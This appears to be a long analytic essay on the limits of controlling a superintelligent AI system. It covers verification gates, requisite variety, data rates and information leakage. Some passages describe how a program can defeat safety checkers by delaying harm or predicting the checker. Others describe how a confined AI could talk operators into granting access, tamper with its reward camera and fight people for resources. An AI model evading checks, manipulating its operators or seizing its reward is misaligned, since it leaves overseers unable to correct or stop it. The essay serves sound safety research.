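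A checker can determine whether a program will do harm within a fixed time. To test the first hour, for example, it can run the program in isolation for an hour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result for corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct the system or shut it down. No algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, but a verifier can efficiently check a fixed number of steps.

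Finding a program safe for one hour shows nothing about what it will do in the next. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) demonstrates this with a "slow copy" of a dangerous program, which wastes steps until the tested period is over and then does what the original does. An operator therefore has to stop the program when that period ends.

A checker that is always right also cannot be much faster than running the program. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. He tested eight checkers against such programs. The one that simulated the whole period was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

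Ordinary programs are far easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results give little reason to trust such tests on a superintelligent system, which could write programs specifically to pass them.

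Finite memory also removes the obstacle in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it receives no new input and follows fixed rules, it must halt or repeat a configuration within that many steps, so a checker could watch until one of these happens. But 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow about 2 × 10^90 configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, engineers need proofs that cover many configurations at once.

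### A gate that refuses whatever it cannot prove

Suppose a confined system writes programs to operate a valve in a chemical plant, and the engineers want to ensure that no program ever opens the valve past 10 units. They put a gate between the system and the plant. For each program, the gate spends up to an hour generating possible proofs that the program stays within this limit and checking each one mechanically. It runs the program if it finds a valid proof and blocks it otherwise.

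The gate always finishes because it stops after an hour, and it runs only programs that it has proved safe. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) proves more generally that a search through a limited number of candidate proofs always ends and returns "yes" only if one of them passes the check.

| Program | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the valve to 3, then to 5, and halts | A proof that lists both settings | Runs |
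| Adjusts the valve forever, but replaces any setting above 10 with 10 | A proof that every setting is at most 10 | Runs |
| Sets the valve to 12 | No proof, because none exists | Refused |
| Searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and sets the valve to 12 if it finds one | No proof, because the conjecture is unsolved | Refused |

The gate can approve the program that runs forever, because a program does not have to halt to be provably safe. The Goldbach program is an example of HaltHarm, with the valve setting as the harmful command. It does not produce a contradiction here, because a refusal shows only that the gate found no proof, not whether the search would ever halt.

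This makes the gate less useful. It refuses the Goldbach program, which is probably harmless, and would refuse a useful program whose shortest proof took 61 minutes to find. More time or a better prover would help, but could not remove the problem entirely. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a proof of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A gate that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. He shows that for every reliable set of rules, there is a safe program of roughly the same length that the rules fail to approve.

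How many safe programs a gate rejects in practice depends on the programs and on how good its proofs are. Pérez-Acle tried a crude safety test on every machine of a simple type. The test passes a machine only if it contains no forbidden instruction. It passed 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods certified for safety 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, without a mistake, though real programs are much longer.

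Engineers already use gates like this. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies the proof. A superintelligent system could supply proofs for its own programs, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. The engineers would still need a correct proof checker and tamper-resistant hardware that behaves as the proof assumes. They would also have to choose the right rule, because the gate in the example would let through a program that did harm without opening the valve past 10.

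### Whether restricted programs would be useful enough

Alfonseca and colleagues reply to this approach in both versions of their article. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets a specification, works only on highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used for scheduling trains. They argue that a superintelligent system could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change without an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

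This is a serious practical objection, but it is not part of the proof. CSER replies that engineers could design a system not to run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A system looking for a vaccine has no obvious reason to run a program chosen only because nobody can tell whether it halts. However, CSER concedes that a complex system may be unpredictable in practice. It may also be too complicated for anyone to find the proof that a gate requires, even if the proof exists.

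In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building systems from parts with proven properties. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always halts. A filter can then check its output and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. If the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent, it may never reach a final output, so they add a counter that forces it to stop. They acknowledge that the defaults may make the system less accurate, and that the main difficulty is defining which outputs are acceptable.

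Gumbau Mezquita disputes how widely this result applies. He accepts that a checker can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the work may be infeasible. But a system that rewrites itself may become a different system, and he proves that no general procedure can tell whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This conclusion is too strong. If the nth version of a program only prints the number n, its behaviour changes with every version, but a one-line proof shows that every version is safe. Operators could also freeze the system and put each new version through the gate before running it.

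He makes a similar argument about using one AI system to supervise another. A supervisor able to follow everything a general system does would itself be general and would need its own supervisor. The valve gate avoids this regress because it only has to check whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, which a simple program can do.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that people cannot have both full control of an advanced AI system and full safety. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as its passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger asked to stop because he wants a toilet,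 and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and might take the passenger to a gym because it thinks he needs exercise.

His clearest proof concerns explicit control. A system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This proves that no machine can carry out every order, since some orders contradict themselves. The same is true of a soldier or a very simple robot, so the result has little to do with intelligence. The proof also doesn't rule out other means of control, because a person who has given a paradoxical order can still cut the system's power.

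The rest of his case depends on premises he does not prove. He argues that delegated control leaves people subject to the system's judgment, and that the two intermediate kinds trade control for safety. This is a plausible account of steering a system that understands more than its users. But he calls greater autonomy "synonymous with decreased safety", which assumes much of what he needs to show. He treats capability control even more briefly, saying it is generally agreed to be a temporary measure at best.

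He then collects impossibility results from other fields, mostly as direct quotations, and admits that quoting this way forces him to cherry-pick. Many of these results are proven theorems. He reasons that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another unsolvable problem. To use a theorem this way, he would have to show that controlling AI requires what the theorem rules out. Without that missing step, the theorem provides only an analogy. In control theory, for example, a system is controllable if some signal can move it into any of its possible states, but an operator who only wants to stop a machine just needs to reach a state in which it is off.

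Yampolskiy himself quotes some good objections. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who declares safe AI impossible makes a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible, unless they produce a proof. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved the problem solvable either. That is a good reason for caution if one failure could be fatal, but it doesn't show that every attempt would fail.

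### Predicting harm and limiting effects

Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed room with no screen and no data line does not meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. They reject such isolation because people would lose the system's benefits. Their theorem therefore applies to strategies meant to block all harmful actions and no harmless ones.

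An operator can cut the power without computing Harm(R, D), because this stops the computer whatever the program was about to do. The operator can also set a timer to cut the power after an hour, which requires no knowledge of the program either. But the program could still cause harm during that hour, and switching the machine off would not undo it.

Limits on the machine's effects can also work during the hour. Step 3 of the proof requires a command that harms people. If the boundary blocks every such command, HaltHarm harms nobody, whether or not T halts, and the proof no longer applies. Engineers at the chemical plant could fit a metal stop that keeps the valve from opening past 10 units. The stop would work on every program, including those nobody can classify. But the engineers would still have to know that 10 units is a safe amount and that the valve is the only way the system can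 do damage.

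## How much a slower and simpler controller can regulate

The metal stop on the chemical plant's valve is about as simple as a controller can be, yet it works on programs nobody can analyse. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, helps explain when such a simple controller is enough. Its results quantify how many different responses, how much information and how much speed a controller needs.

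### Disturbances and responses

Suppose the weather cools a 20-degree room by anywhere from 0 to 5 degrees, and a heater adds 0, 2 or 4 degrees, depending on its setting. The table shows the resulting temperature for each combination.

| Cooling by the weather | Heater off | Heater low (+2) | Heater high (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
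| 4 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

If the heater stays on one setting, the room can end up at six different temperatures. Someone who watches the weather can reduce these to two by leaving the heater off when the weather takes away 0 or 1 degree, setting it to low for 2 or 3, and setting it to high for 4 or 5. The room is then always at 19 or 20 degrees, and nobody can get fewer than two temperatures with this heater.

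The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the general rule in 1956 and called it the law of requisite variety. He used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities. The rule holds here because no temperature appears twice in the same column, so each setting can produce a given temperature in only one kind of weather. Three settings can therefore produce that temperature in at most three kinds of weather, so six kinds of weather must result in at least 6 / 3 = 2 different temperatures.

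The same reasoning applies to a machine whose actions are the disturbances. If it has 1,024 possible actions and its operator has 8 responses, at least 1,024 / 8 = 128 outcomes remain. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(regulator)

When all possibilities are equally likely, H is the base-2 logarithm of their number, in bits. The machine has 10 bits of variety and the operator has 3, which leaves at least 7 bits, or 128 outcomes. The operator can counter a full 3 bits only if his response depends entirely on what the machine does. If he chose among his eight responses by rolling an eight-sided die, he would counter none of the machine's variety.

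A system's capability is different from its variety, the number of actions it can take. Stockfish has about as many legal moves as a beginner, and a machine that prints random numbers has enormous variety but no intelligence. Some writers take the law to show that people cannot control a more capable system, but they assume that such a system has more possible actions than people have responses.

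Even a system that is not very capable can overwhelm people with variety. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts swamped with fake evidence and journals swamped with fake papers. A clerk could reject any one of these, but not thousands at once. People who rely on AI for too long may also lose skills, and with them some of the responses they could otherwise make. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control in this way without any AI system gaining it.

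Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways to build a controller. Ashby had already conceded part of this, writing that the law concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not rest on experiment. The law therefore restricts the operator of a real machine only if the machine's table meets the condition in the proof.

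### Switches, narrow outlets and wide targets

The condition is that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. The heater meets this condition because the same setting produces a different temperature in each kind of weather. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference article, uses the same condition to explain why a regulator needs at least as many counteractions as there are disturbances to block their effects completely.

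An off switch breaks the condition because the machine ends up off whether it was designing a vaccine, playing chess or planning an escape. The column for "off" contains the same entry 1,024 times, so a single response reduces 1,024 possible actions to one outcome.

Ashby extended his law to cover repeated entries. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by the logarithm of k. *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes this term as K and attributes it to buffering, which reduces the variety of disturbances before the regulator has to respond, as thick walls do for a room. With an off switch, K is 10 bits, and the minimum for the machine with 1,024 actions becomes 10 − 3 − 10 = −3, which rules nothing out because it is negative.

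Switching the machine off leaves only one possible outcome for what it does from then on, and that isn't the outcome people built it to produce.

An operator who wants to keep the machine running can reduce the variety he has to match by restricting its outputs. Suppose its only outlet is a panel of eight lights that come on one at a time. Its 1,024 possible actions then reach the outside as eight signals, so eight responses may be enough. But the law gives only a minimum, and an operator with a thousand responses would still fail if none of them led to the outcome he wanted. The calculation also assumes that the machine can't affect the outside except through the panel.

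A controller also needs fewer responses when its target is wider. A heater needs six settings to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees, but only two, adding 0 and 3 degrees, to keep it anywhere from 18 to 20. So limiting a system usually takes less variety than steering it. If all 128 remaining outcomes in the earlier example are harmless, the operator's eight responses are enough.

### Whether a regulator must be a model

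In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The title seems to imply that a superintelligent system would be difficult to control, because a model that could predict its thoughts would presumably have to be about as intelligent as it is.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean something like a simplified copy, in which several states of the original may share one state of the copy. The best rule for the heater is a model in this sense, because it maps six kinds of weather onto three settings. But if the heater had two identical buttons for "high", someone who pressed whichever he felt like would keep the room just as steady, even though the weather would no longer determine which button he pressed.

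Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". John Baez and John Wentworth had noticed this limit earlier in blog posts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Even where the theorem applies, the model can leave out nearly everything about the system. Ashby observed that anyone can tell whether a product is even by knowing only whether each factor is even. He advised observers of very large systems to give up trying to know the whole system and to look for partial knowledge that suits their purpose. An operator who has to keep a computer's power consumption below two kilowatts needs a meter, but doesn't need to know what the computer is calculating.

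Virgo and colleagues also offer a repaired theorem that covers every good regulator. They describe the regulator and its environment as two machines that affect each other step by step. An observer decides which combinations of their states are acceptable. The regulator counts as good if there is a set of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives signals, so every good regulator has a model in this sense.

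The model may be trivial, however. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and senses nothing. Its only "belief" is that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open, and this never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, has to revise his view of the case with every clue. Because of cases like the doorstop, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

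A prison wall blocks a prisoner passively, so nobody has to work out what he is planning. Its builders need to know that nothing he can do will get him outside, but they can work this out before he arrives. With a superintelligent system, the difficulty would be to establish that the set of safe states is closed, meaning that no action can lead out of it, including actions that nobody has thought of.

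The repaired theorem covers only systems that change in distinct steps and involve no chance. According to the paper that presents it, extending it to systems that do involve chance is not straightforward. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats the world and the regulator as programs that exchange data, and derives probabilistic versions of the theorem.

### Keeping pace with an unstable system

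The data-rate theorem, a result from control engineering, covers how quickly the operator must respond, which is not part of Ashby's table. It applies to unstable systems, in which small errors grow unless someone corrects them, as when someone balances a broom on their palm.

Suppose a cart drifts so that any error in its position doubles every second, and its controller knows the position to within one metre. A second later, the controller knows it only to within two metres. A one-bit message, "left half" or "right half", narrows this to one metre again, and the controller can use it to push the cart back. With less than one bit per second on average, the uncertainty grows without limit, and no controller can keep the cart near its target position.

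If errors grow by a factor of λ every second, the controller needs log2 |λ| bits per second. A complicated system may have several independent patterns in which errors grow, which engineers call unstable modes. Each of them makes its own demand on the channel, as *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows for noisy communication links. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, the channel's rate R must therefore satisfy

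R > log2 |λ1| + log2 |λ2| + … + log2 |λn|

where the sum covers only the unstable modes. Errors in the other modes die away by themselves, so correcting them takes no information.

The classical theorem assumes that measurements are perfect and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove that the same minimum applies to the measurements themselves. If the sensors supply less information than the unstable modes generate, no later processing can make up the difference. Meeting the minimum is not always enough, since their guarantee requires extra information when the controller's remaining uncertainty does not follow a bell curve.

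### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister surveyed many kinds of human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and estimated that people act at only about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. In typing, that includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second. Each character carries only about one bit, because readers can guess most letters of English from the context, so the total is roughly 10 bits per second.

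Zheng and Meister put the total input from a person's senses at about a billion bits per second, so almost none of it affects what the person does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute their estimate of 10 bits per second for human behavior. It also lists higher rates of about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading.

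If a system has 1,000 unstable modes and errors in each double every second, each mode needs log2 2 = 1 bit per second, so the controller needs more than 1,000 bits per second. One person supplies about a hundredth of that. If the system ran a hundred times more slowly, errors would double every 100 seconds, each mode would need 0.01 bits per second, and the total would fall to just over 10 bits per second. One person could almost stabilize it. If the person could supply information at the rate of speech, slowing the system about 26 times would be enough. Operators might slow a computer by restricting its power or clock speed, but this would not slow events it had already set in motion outside.

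The thousand modes are only an illustration, because nobody knows how to describe a superintelligent system as a set of modes, and it would certainly not be linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point and keeping it within a set are fundamentally different problems. In linear systems, similar methods handle both and lead to the same theorem. Keeping a superintelligent system within bounds may therefore not require the information needed to steer it to a point.

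The theorem also applies to any controller, human or not. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could keep them level by hand. A flight computer corrects them many times a second while the pilot chooses where to go. The computer is much simpler than the pilot, but it is fast, and its designers knew in advance which quantities it had to hold steady. Designers of a similar device for a superintelligent system would have to know this too.

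Designers could also make "off" the system's stable state. On some trains, the brakes come on if the driver takes his foot off a pedal. A computer could likewise shut down unless an operator renewed its permission every hour. If the operator fell asleep, the computer would shut down and stay off without anyone sending it information.

### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculate how much a controller gains by looking at the system before it acts. They measure control by the reduction in uncertainty about the system's state:

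reduction with looking ≤ best reduction without looking + information gained by looking

All three quantities are in bits, so each bit of information is worth at most one extra bit of control.

A coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller wants it to show heads. He can leave it alone or turn it over. If he doesn't look, neither action helps, because the odds stay the same. If he looks, he gains one bit of information and can make sure the coin shows heads. But if he can also replace the coin with one placed heads up, he doesn't need to look, because this works whichever way the first coin was lying.

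An off switch works like the swap. If a machine is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, an operator who can only exchange one state for another must learn all ten bits of information about its current state to be sure of putting it in the state he wants. If he switches it off instead, he removes all ten bits of uncertainty without learning anything. Touchette and Lloyd note that the lost uncertainty has to reappear in the controller or its surroundings, typically as a little heat.

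Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies to a single intervention. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended it to other cost functions. A machine that reliably does the wrong thing is entirely predictable, so control requires more than reducing uncertainty, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge.

### Slow people and fast machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people's slowness might cancel out their control over machines. A driver, for example, may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it. Wiener argued that if people use a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they want. Like Good a few years later, he made safety depend on the machine's purpose.

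His warning applies to stopping a machine as well as steering it. A stop switch needs very little variety or information, but the operator has to press it before the damage is done. If a machine can do irreversible harm within a second, an operator who takes two seconds to press the switch will be too late, even if he notices the problem at once. A timer or barrier set up in advance avoids this delay.

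In Aguirre's example, a chief executive lives fifty times more slowly than his company. He experiences its eight-hour day as less than ten minutes and its 250-day working year as about five working days, so a report is out of date by the time he has read it. If he acts at 10 bits per second of his own time, he supplies only 0.2 bits for each second of the company's time.

Ordinary chief executives cannot follow most of what their companies do either. They can still run them partly because some decisions come up much less often than others. Chin and colleagues distinguish broad, long-term strategic decisions from the tactical decisions that support them and the operational decisions that carry out the tactical ones. Choosing which countries to sell in might take a few bits a year, while answering customers takes thousands of bits an hour. A slow executive could make the strategic decisions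 himself and delegate the rest.

But this works only if the staff's goals fit his own, which Chin and colleagues treat as a separate requirement for control. Staff with other goals could settle most matters before they reached him and choose which options he saw for the rest. Delegation therefore lets a slow controller steer fast subordinates who are broadly aligned with him, but it does little to help people control a superintelligent system that works against them.

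The executive might still be able to close the company, since the order to stop paying its bills is short and does not depend on what the staff are doing. But if he takes an hour to decide, the staff have fifty hours to prepare, more than a working week. His power to close the company depends on whether they find another source of money in that time.

### Effects that nobody tracks

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that no control loop could keep advanced AI safe in the long run, even if the AI ran the loop itself. Such a loop has to detect what is happening, model it, predict the effects, compare them with what people want, and correct the difference. Its signals can track only a tiny part of what a large machine does to its surroundings.

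Ellen and Landry apply this to machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts. Some of its untracked side effects will happen to help its components last or multiply, and those components will become more common, as in evolution. The conditions that suit hardware differ from those that suit people. For example, making chips requires melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, while human cells need roughly room temperature. They conclude that the machinery's surroundings would gradually change until people could not live in them.

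One critic replied that some intelligent systems could manage their side effects in some possible worlds, so Ellen and Landry would have to show what makes this impossible in ours. Ellen answered that evolution acts on all of a machine's physical effects, while control acts on only a few.

This comparison does not prove the case, because a regulator does not have to track every effect. Many effects die away, many make no difference to anyone, and a barrier can block others without anyone having to tell them apart. The limit in the data-rate theorem depends only on errors that grow, and a similar argument about AI would have to show that harmful side effects grow faster than any loop could correct them. Ellen and Landry have not calculated the rate of growth or the rate of correction. Their conclusion also concerns machinery that no longer needs people, whereas people who still make its parts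 can refuse to supply them.

### What the operator has to know

The results in this section mostly restrict how well an operator can steer a system. An operator who wants one particular outcome has to tell apart disturbances that need different responses, have a suitable response to each, and act before errors grow too large. At 10 bits per second, people could not do this unaided if a fast system were working against them. Limiting the system is less demanding, because they can choose a wide target, narrow its output channel or build a fixed barrier. To stop it, they need a switch that reaches every part of it in time.

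Most operators would want to stop a machine only when it was about to do harm, and for that they need some information, though it can be very little. If one in 1,024 equally likely actions is harmful, a warning light that comes on only for that action supplies about 0.011 bits per action on average. But an answer that contains little information can still be hard to find, and no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will do harm.

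Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies to every controller, however intelligent. A superintelligent system would also need information about events outside its room to steer them, and that information would have to cross the room's boundary.

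## Limiting what the system can learn

An operator who controls a system's inputs can try to steer it towards doing what he wants by sending instructions or rewards. He can also try to limit what it can do by withholding information it would need. Withholding information works only if the system can't infer it from what it does receive.

### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a very capable reasoner could infer from very little data. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a binary message. The message lasts about seven weeks and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. Its recipients, who have an average IQ of 140, work out that it is a single picture, and they have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. By the fifth picture, their theory of the senders' physics predicts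 almost exactly what they see.

The people are a simulation running on the senders' computer, and they live far faster than the senders do. The people learn the senders' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and get someone to mix vials that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

The senders correspond to human programmers and the people to an AI system. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence in front of him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite theory.

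titotal, who is a computational physicist, replies that a few frames fit far too many theories. The apple might be falling because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the system would have to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than the apple.

Two falling apples would not help much, because the attraction between them is tiny. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, it is less than three trillionths of a newton. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, he needed heavy lead balls and a specially built balance protected from draughts. titotal also says that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics,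 made with code that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

In the discussion *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one commenter said that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same fall, and that a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find Einstein's just as natural. titotal answered that a constant downward acceleration explains the video of the apple more simply than either theory. Another commenter noted that the system would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera on a planet with apples, which takes far more description than the laws of physics do.

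titotal argues against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, because he takes him to mean that the system would think general relativity fairly likely. A good enough mathematician could invent the theory without seeing any video, so having it on a list of hypotheses shows little about what the frames reveal. To act on the theory, the system would need evidence that favoured it over its rivals, and titotal is right that three frames provide almost none. He concedes that a real system would have much more to go on.

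### What an input can reveal

A message of k bits can take only 2^k different values. A reasoner with no other information can therefore reach at most 2^k different conclusions, so it can identify the correct hypothesis from at most 2^k equally likely ones. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one object from 1,048,576.

This limit hardly restricts the webcam. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. A commenter on titotal's post cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics would fit into about 500 bits. But most of the frames' bits describe the colours of an apple, so the number of bits does not measure how much the frames reveal about gravity.

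Information theory measures this separately. The information that an input Y carries about a fact X is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after seeing Y. Suppose the system then works out a conclusion Z from Y, with no other source of information about X. The data processing inequality says that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

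However clever the processing is, the conclusion Z can't carry more information about the fact X than the input Y did. Anyone who has Y could do the same processing, so they know at least as much about X as someone who has only Z.

A more intelligent reasoner can still use much more of the available information. Suppose an operator gives the system the number 8,051 and says it is the product of two primes. The number determines the primes, but a slower reasoner has to try one division after another to find them. A cleverer one notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Sending only the product would therefore not hide the primes from the system.

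Suppose someone tosses a coin in an empty room and pockets it without looking, and the toss leaves no trace. No input to the system carries any information about the result, so the mutual information I(X;Y) is zero. A superintelligent system would guess correctly half the time, like anyone else. If a witness saw the coin but misreported it one time in four, the report would carry about 0.19 bits. Anyone relying on it could be right at most 75% of the time, however intelligent they were.

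It is hard for the operator to know which case he is in. From a request for a vaccine, the system can infer that people exist, that they fall ill and that they want to avoid illness. Even a system that could sense only the frequency of its mains power would have a clue to its location, because mains electricity alternates 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in the United States. The inequality also includes everything the system received earlier, such as its training data. An input that means nothing by itself may reveal a great deal to a system that can already interpret it.

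### Predicting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a slightly inaccurate measurement eventually makes prediction useless. Weather forecasts are useful for about ten days. After that, historical averages for the place and season are more accurate.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast lasts about ten days, since 2^10 is 1,024. Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately adds only ten more days. A hundred-day forecast would need an initial error about 10^30 times smaller than the error that makes it useless, and quantum uncertainty rules out unlimited precision. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements, but could not recover precision they lack.

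Chaos still allows some planning. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down but can predict roughly how many will. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it rather than calculating its path several bounces ahead. A superintelligent system could similarly choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. If it kept receiving fresh measurements, it could also correct its errors as they grew. Cutting the data line would prevent these corrections, so chaos limits an isolated system more than a connected one.

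Human behaviour may be partly chaotic too, although researchers do not know how much chaos in single neurons affects what a person does. If it does affect behaviour, a system could not predict exactly what an operator would do next week, but it might still predict which arguments usually persuade people.

### Steering by reward

An instruction steers a system only if the system is disposed to follow it. Developers often create such dispositions through reinforcement learning, which gives the system a number, called a reward, based on how well it has done, and makes behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. If a system came to value the reward itself, the operator might seem able to control it through rewards, however intelligent it was.

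Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take over the source of its reward. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The argument runs as follows:

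1. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses: that its reward is the number on the box, or that it is the number the camera sees.
2. The agent can test them cheaply by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera.
3. If the reward rises to 1, the agent learns that only the camera's view matters.
4. Its best plan is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera and stop anyone from removing it. More energy and stronger defences would always make this a little more certain, so the agent would compete with people for resources.

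This is a more dangerous version of the problem with the falling apple, because the operator's data fit a theory he did not intend. For the problem to arise, the agent must be able to form such hypotheses, see the value of testing them, and plan rationally for future reward. It must also have no strong built-in preference for the intended reading, and testing must require little sacrifice. The catastrophic ending further assumes that some available action would secure the reward and that the agent would defeat people who tried to stop it. The second assumption is close to the claim that the more intelligent side wins. If the agent cannot reach the camera or anyone who can, it may want to take over its reward but be unable to.

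Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward changes a system during training but does not necessarily make the system want reward. A program rewarded for solving mazes might come to seek the exit instead. A system that does not want reward would not seize it for its own sake, but its operator also could not steer it by promising more.

Cohen, Hutter and Badri Vellambi proposed a different answer in 2020. The operator sits in the sealed room with the computer, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent values only the rewards it receives before then, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world. It could still manipulate the operator, and its designers would have to make sure it ignored everything after the door opened. Neither answer covers an agent that values reward far into the future and can reach the source of that reward.

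### Systems that already know about people

A large language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, called a token, in a huge collection of documents. After this stage, called pretraining, developers usually train the model further, often with rewards, and then fix its internal numbers, called weights, before people use it. Operators then steer it mostly with written instructions. The model receives both these instructions and the documents it reads as text, so a document can contain instructions of its own.

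Developers train the leading models on much of the public internet, which includes psychology textbooks, accounts of famous frauds and manuals for the computers the models run on. An operator who cut off such a model's access to new data would keep recent news from it, but the model would already have information about how people think and how networks work.

Removing knowledge from a model after training works poorly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares a leading "unlearning" method with filtering, which removes the relevant material from the data before pretraining. Restoring the missing knowledge to the largest model took 13 times as much training text after the best filter as after unlearning. Efforts to keep knowledge from a model should therefore begin before training.

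### Filtering the training data

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a small model to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch with and without those documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. It caused no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. But a two-stage filter that included their most accurate classifier slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, which suggests it is hard to tell in advance what a model will learn from.

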